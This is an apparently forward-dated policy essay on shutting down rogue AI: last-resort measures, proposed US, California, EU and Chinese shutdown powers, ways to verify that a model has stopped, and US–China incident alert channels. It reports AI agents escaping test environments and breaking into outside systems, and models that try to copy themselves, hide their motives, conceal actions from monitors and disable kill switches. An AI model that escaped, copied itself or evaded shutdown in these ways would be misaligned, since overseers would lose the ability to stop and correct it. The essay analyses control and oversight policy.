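An internet shutdown might target the gateway protocols that independent networks use to exchange information about which addresses they can reach. A network that withdraws these announcements becomes unreachable from the rest of the internet. Facebook accidentally withdrew its own in 2021 and went offline for about six hours, during which some of its engineers had trouble getting into their buildings. A worldwide shutdown would require the same failure in tens of thousands of networks. According to 112.ua, Vermeer thinks the number of cables and the redundancy built into the system could make disconnection practically impossible.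 A partial cut would also hamper the people trying to respond, while a copy of the model could keep running on local machines.

A high-altitude nuclear explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can disrupt or destroy electronics over a wide area. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out some streetlights in Hawaii, nearly 900 miles away. A pulse from that height can reach the ground up to about 1,400 miles away in every direction. Over the central United States, it would expose hospitals, water systems and the responders' own equipment across most of the country and parts of Canada and Mexico. A well-shielded data centre might survive, and any copy of the model on another continent would. Other nuclear powers would see a missile launch and have only minutes to decide whether it was the start of a war.

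The third measure is less destructive in principle. It would use "hunter/killer" AI agents, an idea Vermeer has explored, to track down a rogue system and disrupt it. The agents might find copies of the system faster than human investigators, but they would have to enter computers in many countries without permission, which those countries could mistake for an attack. They would also need to be at least as capable as their target in the relevant skills, and their operators would need a reliable way to stop them afterwards.

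## Deciding who may order a shutdown and proving it worked

Vermeer's last resorts are meant for a system that nobody can reach. In most emergencies the developer can still stop its own model, but may hesitate, refuse, or disagree that anything is seriously wrong. Several US proposals from 2026 would let a public official or a judge decide instead. None had become law by late November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

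### The American proposals

The AI Kill Switch Act is the most detailed proposal. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the US House of Representatives on 23 July (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Within 90 days, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to make a rule requiring large AI companies to be able to stop a model's output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. If a "covered incident" then occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where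 practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed.

California has been slower. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a kill-switch requirement in 2024 and revived the idea two years later, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, requires a state agency to recommend changes to the law by 16 November and to consider a kill switch that an independent organisation would check on an ongoing basis, but it gives nobody the power to stop a model.

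The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the results on 18 November. They include a power that would let state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

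In a letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom dated 15 October, Anthropic proposed letting a judge decide. Independent evaluators would report risks to California's attorney general, who could ask a court to pause a model. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). OpenAI sent its own recommendations five days later, supporting shutdown controls but not court orders to block models.

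Two further bills share the title AI Emergency Button Act. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought unanimous consent in mid-September to advance his bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), an opinion piece that supports Paul, reports that he cited risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. The bill can still go through the ordinary procedure, but *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) had already reported that senators doubted any of the AI bills then before them would advance.

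Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced the House bill of the same name on 24 September, as McEachran (2026) notes in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Feldgoise and colleagues list it, along with Senate bill 5417 (probably Kennedy's), among the proposals to require kill switches. They say some of these proposals would also let officials order the use of a kill switch.

The table compares three of the American designs with a European power that already exists.

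| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | Anthropic's proposal to California | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may order | Secretary of Homeland Security | State officials | A court, at the attorney general's request | European Commission |
| On what finding | A covered incident has occurred | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | Near-term risk of catastrophic harm | Action is "necessary and appropriate" |
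| Against whom | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from models that cost over $100 million in computing power | Developers of large AI systems | AI developers | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market |
| For how long | No limit stated | For the legislature to set | For the court to set | No limit stated |
| Review | Petition to the Secretary within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days | For the legislature to set | A judge decides at the outset | EU courts |
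| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | For the legislature to set | Contempt of court | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Status | Introduced July 2026 | Published November 2026; awaiting a bill | Letter of October 2026 | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |

Three members of the House also outlined a SAFE AI Act on 19 November, with emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". One of them described it as a floor that states could build on, according to Bureau of AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would also let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. If Congress passed that version, California's shutdown power might never take effect.

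### What the Kill Switch Act would and would not reach

Under the Act's harm trigger, an unintended act by a model becomes a covered incident only after it has killed at least ten people or done $100 million of damage. The Act's other triggers require no harm. They include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealing an action from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model outside structured testing pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that definition covers a customer-service agent that improves its figures by closing complaints without solving them. In an article defending the bill, Lieu describes a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk, with full shutdown only as a last resort. The text does not require a catastrophic risk for loss of control, so only the proportionality requirement would limit the response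 to minor cases.

The Act may also fail to cover the kind of incident that made it popular. Lawmakers cite OpenAI's runaway test as evidence that safety cannot rest on voluntary commitments alone, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. But the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. The bill requires red-teaming to happen in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing".

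It is also unclear whether the Act would cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. A company falls under the Act if it offers the technology to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it, but OpenAI was not selling that model to anyone. CISA could probably fix this, because it would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year. It would have no similar power to change the definition of an incident.

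The cost threshold is more sensible. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour, so the Act would cover roughly the same models as California's SB 53. Like other limits on computing power, the threshold would exempt more capable models as chips and training methods improved.

Two of the enforcement clauses are weak. The maximum fine for defying an order, $20 million, is large for a small company, but a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day and might lose less by paying the fine than by withdrawing its main product. The Secretary can impose the fine only after giving notice and the chance of a hearing, although the Attorney General could go to court in the meantime. The bill also forgives violations that result from a "technical defect" if the company corrects them within 30 days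 of discovering them. A developer whose switch failed in an emergency, as OpenAI's automatic shutdown did on 20 September, could apparently avoid a penalty by repairing it within that time.

### Powers outside the United States

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply. Before making the request, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. This procedure is better suited to a model that breaks the rules for months than to stopping an agent during an attack. It also applies only to the European market, so a provider could withdraw a model from Europe and keep running it in the United States.

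China's 2023 rules for generative AI let regulators order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The internet regulator can have a service based abroad blocked if it breaks the rules. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, but not models that a company develops and uses only internally. OpenAI's worst incidents of 2026 began with models used internally.

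The British government has declined to create a kill switch. The objection quoted in the headline of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, published on 14 September, is that systems built in the United States would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is hard to answer for superintelligence, since a British minister cannot switch off a data centre in Virginia, but it is a much less convincing argument against having any shutdown power at all. A power limited to equipment and companies on British soil would have some use even if it did nothing about the largest risk, because Britain has its own data centres, an agent could attack British hospitals from one of them, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

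### Whether officials should have the power

Supporters argue that companies have a financial reason to keep their models running. A company that earns $55 million a day from its models loses revenue every day they are off, while much of the harm from leaving them on falls on other people. Lieu adds that American officials currently have no option between inaction and "a shutdown felt around the world". He has a point, since the June order to Anthropic relied on an export law written for other purposes. He argues that officials should settle the procedure before an emergency.

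The incidents of 2026 offer limited support for this argument. In July OpenAI failed to stop its agents mainly because it did not know what they were doing, and the government knew even less. A shutdown power helps when a company understands the danger and refuses to act, and none of the year's well-documented incidents clearly fits that description. The power may still be worth having, because a developer that expects an official to order a broad shutdown has a reason to make a narrow one first. DW points out that the Kill Switch Act would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, because their staff operate the controls.

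Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argues that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off, and when it would be justified. That criticism is only partly fair to Lieu's bill, which names the decision-maker and lists the actions but has a vague trigger for loss of control. It fits California's plan better. Bureau of AI observes that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgement rather than measurements. No law could list every future emergency, but it could require an official to state in writing, before giving an order, which system is involved, what it has done, why a smaller step would fail, and when the order will lapse.

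The more troubling objection is that an administration could abuse a loose trigger to target a company that had criticised it or supported its opponents. Under Lieu's bill, the company must first appeal to the official who gave the order. The petition does not suspend the order, and it counts as refused if the Secretary has not answered after five days. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. Without an expiry date, a baseless order could last for months.

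Rapid court review would remove much of this danger. In American federal courts, a judge can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A shutdown law could let an official stop a model for 72 hours and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Anthropic's plan requires a judge's approval before any shutdown, which is safer for companies but slower in an attack. Courts may become involved whatever legislators do, since four nonprofits have already asked one to freeze frontier development at five companies (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). A judge would find it easier to rule on a single named model than on a whole industry.

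Requiring two people to approve an order also protects against abuse, but it makes a necessary shutdown more likely to be blocked. Suppose each of two officials would approve a needless shutdown 10 per cent of the time and wrongly refuse a necessary one 10 per cent of the time, for unrelated reasons. If both must agree, they would order a needless shutdown 1 per cent of the time and fail to order a necessary one 19 per cent of the time. If either can act alone, the figures would be 19 per cent for needless shutdowns and 1 per cent for missed ones. A sensible law would therefore let one official order a brief, narrow shutdown and require two to widen or extend it.

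Organisations that depend on a model would suffer much of the harm from a shutdown, and McEachran advises them to plan for one. Lieu's bill would have CISA consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to move users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version helps a hospital only if its staff have tested it with their own software. Narrow orders are a less expensive way to limit the damage. Anthropic agrees that every leading company should be able to shut its models down quickly, but it warns that a law covering only full shutdowns could give false comfort, and it prefers steps such as turning off one agent or cutting off one customer.

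An attacker who could forge the Secretary's order, or bribe an employee who carries out such orders, could also use the switch to take a model away from all its users at once. Another attacker could provoke a model into behaving badly so that the government orders the shutdown itself. Checking the order through a second route and requiring two company employees to carry it out would make forgery harder, but neither would expose a staged incident. The best protection against staged incidents is to issue orders that last a short time and affect few people, because the attacker then gains little.

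### Stopping a system in another country

A national shutdown order can take effect abroad, but only through a company that obeys it. Washington's June order ended Anthropic's service in countries that had no say in the decision. It would have had no effect on a stolen copy in one of those countries, because the Commerce Department has no authority over the thief. Lieu's bill would let Homeland Security investigate abroad where the law allows, but not issue an enforceable order to a foreign data centre.

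The simplest remedy is a reciprocal duty to stop a system on request. If an agent on Malaysian servers attacked a Japanese power company, Japan would send Malaysia the network addresses, the times and a sample of the hostile commands. Malaysia would have perhaps an hour to suspend the account or explain its refusal. The suspension would lapse after a day unless Japan supplied fuller evidence. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty to which the United States, Japan and most European countries belong, already includes a similar duty to act quickly on a request. One member can ask another to preserve computer data quickly, for at least 60 days, before making the slower formal request to see it.

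Suspending a service does more damage than copying a log, so governments would want more grounds for refusing a request. The Budapest Convention lets a state refuse a request that would harm its sovereignty or security, and China, which is not a member, would certainly want the same right. A state could also make false requests to disrupt a rival or to find out how quickly it responds. The parties could limit each request to a single account or address and make the requesting state pay for groundless requests. The arrangement would be useful against criminals and accidents, but not if the host government were running the agent itself, because it would deny doing so.

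A treaty body could order pauses instead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty for development above a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the models and the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The advantage for governments is that they could sign the treaty before agreeing on whether AI is too dangerous, as long as they agreed on who would judge that and on what evidence.

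Agreeing on who may order a shutdown may be the harder task. The existing network of institutes does not include China, and its members have no authority to halt a company's work even at home. If a majority could order a pause, China would fear being outvoted by America's allies. If every member had to agree, the country whose developer was under suspicion could block the decision. Any international body would also need the developer's home government to enforce its order. An audit that takes weeks could be a sensible basis for stopping a training run, but it would be too slow to help against an agent already operating outside its developer's control.

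States could instead hold the controls jointly. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain and the United States shared control of Thor nuclear missiles based in England, which needed both a British officer's key and an American officer's key to launch, so neither country could launch them alone. An AI shutdown needs nearly the reverse, because one country should be able to stop a dangerous system without the other's consent, but should not be able to paralyse the other's economy at will.

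One compromise is to use cryptography so that a chip keeps running only if at least two of three parties approve. If the United States, China and a neutral country each held a key, neither rival could switch off the other's chips alone or keep a dangerous system running against the wishes of the other two parties. The neutral country would have the deciding vote when the rivals disagreed, and both would put it under enormous pressure. Neither rival is likely to accept this for all its chips, but they might accept it for one jointly run site, where a needless shutdown would do them little harm.

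### Proving that a site has stopped

A government that asks for a shutdown will want to confirm that it happened. Under Lieu's bill, Homeland Security would verify the shutdown using audits, the system's own records, on-site inspection or other forensic work. A foreign government would usually have to start without inside access.

Anyone can test whether a public service has stopped by sending it requests from several countries. If it still answers, comparing its answers with the original model's known replies to the same questions may reveal whether the developer has substituted another model. These tests cost almost nothing, but they do not reveal whether the developer still uses the model internally.

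Power draw is a good way to check a shutdown when a whole site is supposed to be off. A site with 100,000 chips that uses 140 megawatts at full load might still use around 30 megawatts with its servers idling, and close to nothing with everything switched off. Grid records or thermal images should show a change of that size. They could not confirm that one model had stopped while others kept running. The 25 chips needed to run a trillion-weight model use only 0.025 per cent of the site's power, and ordinary variation would hide the difference.

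Network traffic can help show whether a service or agent has been shut down. Inspectors with taps on a site's cables can see whether connections to the affected customers or victims have ended. But a model working on an internal task may send almost no traffic out of the site, and encrypted traffic from other programs can look much like the model's.

Chips can sign a statement that they no longer have the model loaded, but this is proof only if the other side trusts the chips' security. A method that Perito and Tsudik described for small devices in 2010 requires less trust. The inspector fills a chip's memory with random data, then requests a calculation that needs all of it. A chip that still held the model's weights would not have room for all the data and could not complete the calculation. For 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, the inspector would need about two terabytes of random data.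 Somebody would have to disconnect the disks and outside cables first; otherwise the operator could store the data elsewhere and fetch it when needed. The result would apply only to those 25 chips.

Inspectors can disconnect cables, seal cabinets and compare serial numbers with the register, but the time they take to arrive is a serious drawback. A team that lives near the site might arrive within an hour, while one that needs visas could take a week, giving the operator time to move the model. The parties could install cameras and seals at the largest sites in advance, then send inspectors to examine anything unusual.

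### Drills

Operators should practise using a shutdown switch before anyone relies on it. A simple drill could stop a harmless job running on the developer's ordinary systems. An official would send a signed order, staff would carry it out, and observers would record when the order arrived, when somebody approved it, when the model produced its last output, and whether any part of the job restarted. A more demanding drill would withdraw a real service from a small group of volunteers to find out what else stops working. Similarly, Netflix has for years run a program that switches off its own servers at random, so that engineers have to build services that keep working when servers fail.

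Twelve monthly drills without a failure would show, with about 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 22 per cent. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 drills without a failure. Developers could automate the technical part and run it every day, and use less frequent drills to test people. Some drills should be unannounced, because a developer may perform better when it knows the date. Bureau of AI recommends that organisations record who can disable a system, how long it takes and what breaks downstream, and that they keep the results of failed tests.

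California's order is stronger than Lieu's bill in this respect because it calls for ongoing checks of the switch by an independent organisation. The bill requires Homeland Security to verify compliance after an emergency order but does not expressly require drills beforehand. Scheduled drills would be a fairly easy first step for the United States and China. Each country could stop an agreed job at a named site while the other monitored power use and network traffic and timed the shutdown. The observers would learn how quickly the other side can respond, which has some military value, so the first drills would probably use an old model at an unimportant site.

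### Copies elsewhere

Proving that one site has shut down requires evidence about that site only, but proving that no copy of a model is running anywhere requires evidence about every place with enough chips, including those nobody has found. An inspector who seals a warhead knows that the same warhead is not somewhere else. A model can be copied without changing the original, so inspecting one copy doesn't reveal whether others exist.

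A search that finds no hidden copy of a model's weights is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose investigators think there is a 10 per cent chance that someone has a hidden copy, and their search would find it half the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance is still about 5 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, they would need a search that finds a hidden copy more than nine times out of ten. Cloud companies could scan their storage for the hash of the weights, but a thief can defeat this by changing one weight or encrypting the file. Records of everyone who had access to the weights, and of all the data that left the building, would be more informative, provided the developer was already keeping them before anyone suspected a theft.

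The AI system might add to the uncertainty. Semafor reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. An agent that had copied itself before a shutdown could keep running elsewhere even after its own data centre was completely powered down.

Most governments also would not want every copy destroyed, because investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong. Lieu's bill orders the company to preserve them. A second state would have to accept a narrower assurance, in which the developer lists its known copies, encrypts the ones it must keep, and divides the key between itself and one or more governments. Inspectors could check the seals on those copies as often as they liked, but they would learn of any other copy only if someone reported it or noticed something it did.

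## Setting up emergency channels between developers and states

A government that hears of a hidden copy of a dangerous model, or of an uncontrolled AI agent on someone else's computers, may have only minutes to warn the people who can act. The warning may have to go from a developer to its own government, from one government to another, or from a developer directly to a foreign government or a rival company. Diplomats, nuclear regulators and computer security teams have already worked out much of how to do this, usually after something had gone badly wrong.

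### How older channels were built

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August.

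The hotline between Washington and Moscow used teleprinters rather than telephones. Written messages gave leaders time to think and gave translators an exact text to work from. Each side wrote in its own language and the recipient translated. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A backup radio link through Tangier was needed when a Danish bulldozer driver and a Finnish farmer each cut the cable by accident. The operators encrypted messages by combining each character with a random one from a paper tape that they used only once. Each country delivered its tapes through its embassy in the other's capital. The operators tested the line every hour, the Americans on even hours and the Soviets on odd ones.

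Most urgent notices do not need to go through a president. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Since 1988 their staff have exchanged notices of missile launches and other treaty matters around the clock, largely in fixed formats. The closest precedent for AI is probably the 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to extend this system to cyber incidents. Their computer response teams would exchange technical data, the Centers would carry urgent questions about an incident, and a telephone line would connect the White House's cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

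The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which the Soviet government did not announce for more than two days, led within six months to the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The convention requires a state to notify "forthwith" any country that an accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send whatever it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and its protective measures. Each member names a contact point that is available around the clock. The United States and China both belong, so they have already accepted most of these obligations for reactors.

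Computer security teams built their network more informally. After a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers in November 1988, the US government funded an emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University. Hundreds of these teams, including China's national team, now belong to an international forum founded in 1990. They publish encryption keys and mark messages with "traffic light" colours that show how widely recipients may share them. In 2024 the United Nations added a directory of each country's diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents. The UN periodically sends these contacts test messages to see who replies.

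### Design choices for the three links

The table is a proposal based on these precedents, not a description of any existing AI channel.

| Choice | Developer to its own government | Government to government | Developer to a foreign government or rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Duty officer at the national cyber agency, with engineers from the AI safety institute on call | Duty officer who can wake a senior national security official, plus an engineer | National cyber response team, or the rival's head of security |
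| Text or voice | Telephone call, then a written alert within 30 minutes | Text first, then a call to clarify it | Text, then a call to confirm receipt |
| Language | The country's own | Sender's language, on a form with headings in both | Recipient's language or English, as agreed beforehand |
| Authentication | Call back on a registered number; digitally signed text | Signing keys that officials exchange in person; code words for calls | Published signing keys; confirmation through a known contact |
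| Backup | Phones and laptops that never touch the company's network | A second network, then the embassies | The sender's own government, or an industry body |
| Tests | Weekly, with an unannounced drill every three months | Automatic test every hour, human drill every month | Twice a year |
| Most urgent content | What the system can reach and whether it is still running | Whether anyone intended the event, and what the recipient should do | Addresses, times and stolen passwords |

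#### A developer and its own government

An AI safety institute understands the models best, but a cyber agency is more likely to have staff on duty overnight. The duty officer should therefore sit in the cyber agency and be able to call the institute's engineers. The developer also needs someone with permission to call that officer before its lawyers have finished their review. If that person has to wait for a meeting to get permission, the delay will use up most of the time that good monitoring saves.

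The channel must keep working after an agent has broken into the company's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did on 19 July. An agent with that much access might be able to read the company's emergency emails or send false reassurances. The staff who raise the alarm therefore need separate devices, with signing keys kept off the company's network. AI can now also imitate a familiar voice, so the duty officer should verify a call by hanging up and ringing a registered number.

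Wilkinson and colleagues want companies to expand their emergency lines to national officials and to build similar lines into industry associations. Their proposal covers energy and telecommunications firms as well as AI developers. This makes sense because even after a developer stops its own model, only the power company can tell whether an attack on the grid has ended.

#### Two governments

If Washington and Beijing staffed an emergency channel only during office hours, their staff would never be on duty at the same time. In winter, nine to five in Washington is ten at night to six in the morning in Beijing. Both governments would need staff on duty around the clock, with authority to confirm receipt and to ask a company or network operator for a quick check. A very senior official would be the wrong person to answer first, because they would have to find an engineer to explain the message.

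The 1963 preference for text still holds, because an alert about an AI system will contain network addresses and times that nobody should take down by ear. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a translator who chose the wrong English word could make an accident sound like an attack, or the reverse. The governments should agree on a glossary beforehand, and the form should have a separate field for whether a person directed the system.

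Hourly tests require few resources and detect a fault that occurs at a random moment after half an hour on average, compared with about two weeks for monthly tests. Backup routes help even more. A route that works 99 per cent of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. With a second route of the same quality, both would be down together for less than an hour a year, provided their faults were unrelated. Their faults would be related if both routes ran over the internet and the emergency was an attack on it.

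A valid signature proves only that the message came from somebody with the key, not that its contents are true or that the official who signed it knows everything the developer knows. An attacker could steal a key, so the recipient should confirm the message by a second route before doing anything disruptive, such as disconnecting a power station's computers, though it can start searching its logs immediately.

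#### A developer and a foreign government or rival

OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation. The company reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a case like this, the developer has the evidence, but the affected computers belong to a foreign government. Sending the warning through Washington would add at least one more office that has to understand it and pass it on.

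Direct contact would also have helped OpenAI and Hugging Face, which took days in July to connect their evidence. This might have taken hours if each company had a registered security contact who was required to search the company's logs when a victim sent an address and a time. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a head start because they already exchange information about flaws. A Chinese developer, or a victim that does not train frontier models, would need another channel.

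National cyber response teams could provide a direct link between a developer and a foreign state. They already deal with foreign companies, and a message to an engineer carries less diplomatic weight than one to a ministry. But an American company that contacted China's team directly would have to consider export controls, and it should assume that other parts of the Chinese government would see the message. It could limit the first message to what the victim needs to protect itself and send its own government a copy at the same time. If it waited for that government's approval, the link would no longer be direct.

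### A one-page alert

The 1986 convention is a good model for an alert's contents because it separates the first notice from the fuller account that follows. The example below is an invented alert from the United States to China.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Status | REAL EVENT, NOT AN EXERCISE. Message 1, sent 03:40 UTC. Next update by 04:40 UTC, even if there is nothing new. |
| 2. Sender | US duty officer. Confirm by the second route before taking any step that would disrupt essential services. |
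| 3. What happened | At about 02:10 UTC an AI agent under test at a US company left its test environment. It entered two servers of a freight company in Tianjin. We have no evidence that any person directed it to do so. |
| 4. Systems affected | The two servers at the attached addresses. We have seen no connection to power, hospital or military systems. |
| 5. What is unknown | Whether the agent left software on the servers. Whether it copied passwords. Whether it reached other computers in China. |
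| 6. What we are doing | The company halted the agent at 02:58 and is cancelling its credentials. It has kept the records. |
| 7. What we ask of you | Acknowledge within 15 minutes. Isolate the two servers and preserve their logs. Report any hostile activity after 02:58. |
| 8. Sharing | You may inform the freight company and its network provider. Please consult us before publishing. |

A field that marks each emergency message as a drill or a real event helps prevent confusion between the two. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a false missile warning to the whole state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. It also helps to state when the next update will come, because otherwise the recipient can't tell whether silence means that the danger has passed or that the sender has lost control.

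The sentence about intent in field 3 will matter most to a worried general and is the hardest to prove, so it describes what the sender has found and doesn't promise that the event was an accident. The recipient can check some of the other statements. For example, if hostile commands continue after 02:58, either the shutdown failed or another copy is running, and both sides urgently need to know.

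The alert leaves out how the agent escaped, which model it was and who built it. The freight company does not need these details to defend itself, and describing the escape could help somebody repeat it. Investigators can exchange more details later. But if the recipient needs to recognise the same agent elsewhere, the sender should add the pattern of the agent's commands, even if this reveals something about the developer's system.

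Such a message could reach the other country in about an hour and a half. In OpenAI's escape of 20 September, a person acknowledged the alert within 18 minutes. Engineers might then need half an hour to confirm the event and ring the government, officials another half hour to complete the form, and someone 15 minutes to check the translation. If four agencies also had to approve the wording in turn, at an hour each, the message would take about five and a half hours. The governments should therefore approve the form in advance, so that officials only have to add the facts during an emergency.

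### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US–China incident channel came out of a year of unusually frequent summits. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This public argument gives Chinese officials a reason to say little in the talks.

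Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the American proposal on 20 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026) quotes him describing a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI".

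The governments published the agreement after the presidents' summit in Washington that week. The American text is in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American and Chinese texts.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
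| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| The dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

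The American and Chinese texts are similar enough to show that officials negotiated them together. The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference may be only a matter of taste, but it would become a practical problem if the Chinese took "SI incident" to cover only extremely advanced systems while the Americans took it to cover any AI.

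At the same summit, the two governments separately promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). An AI agent that broke into a military network could fall under both arrangements. The duty officers would need a rule for which line to use, or each might assume the other had sent the warning.

Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, Bessent described the incident channel as a direct link through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The words "its models" suggest that a country would report its own failures, which is a greater commitment than asking about another country's. They might also exclude a case in which a criminal in one country runs a model from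 the other. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, likewise describes the link as something the countries "are establishing", so it was apparently not yet in operation.

Presidents Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump listed "super intelligence" after farm products and energy as an area for more cooperation. Neither Xinhua's account nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions the incident channel. In the interview, Bessent presented the understanding on human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement and spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models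 being used in cyberattacks.

### Whether the dialogue has met

The dialogue has met at least once. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (It was the first under the trade arrangement. Officials of the Biden administration had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not become regular.)

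It is less certain whether the November exchange took place. According to EconoTimes, the governments had not announced a separate date for it by 17 November, and neither appears to have announced since that a separate session was held. Officials might count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, but the presidents also had to cover trade, Taiwan and narcotics in that hour, which would have left little time to discuss who answers an alert.

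The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. AsiaOne's report suggests that they will have to deal with tariff cuts and the trade truce. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the truce runs until 10 January 2027. Neither article lists the incident channel among the expected results. A modest success in Miami would be to set a start date for the channel and name the two offices, which the governments could do without settling anything about chips or tariffs.

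### What remains unpublished

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) found that public documents did not identify the channel's staff, define a reportable incident or explain what either side should do after an alert. It also found that Bessent's November speech gave no start date or procedure. The published wording sets no response time, language, authentication method, backup route or test schedule, and it gives companies no role.

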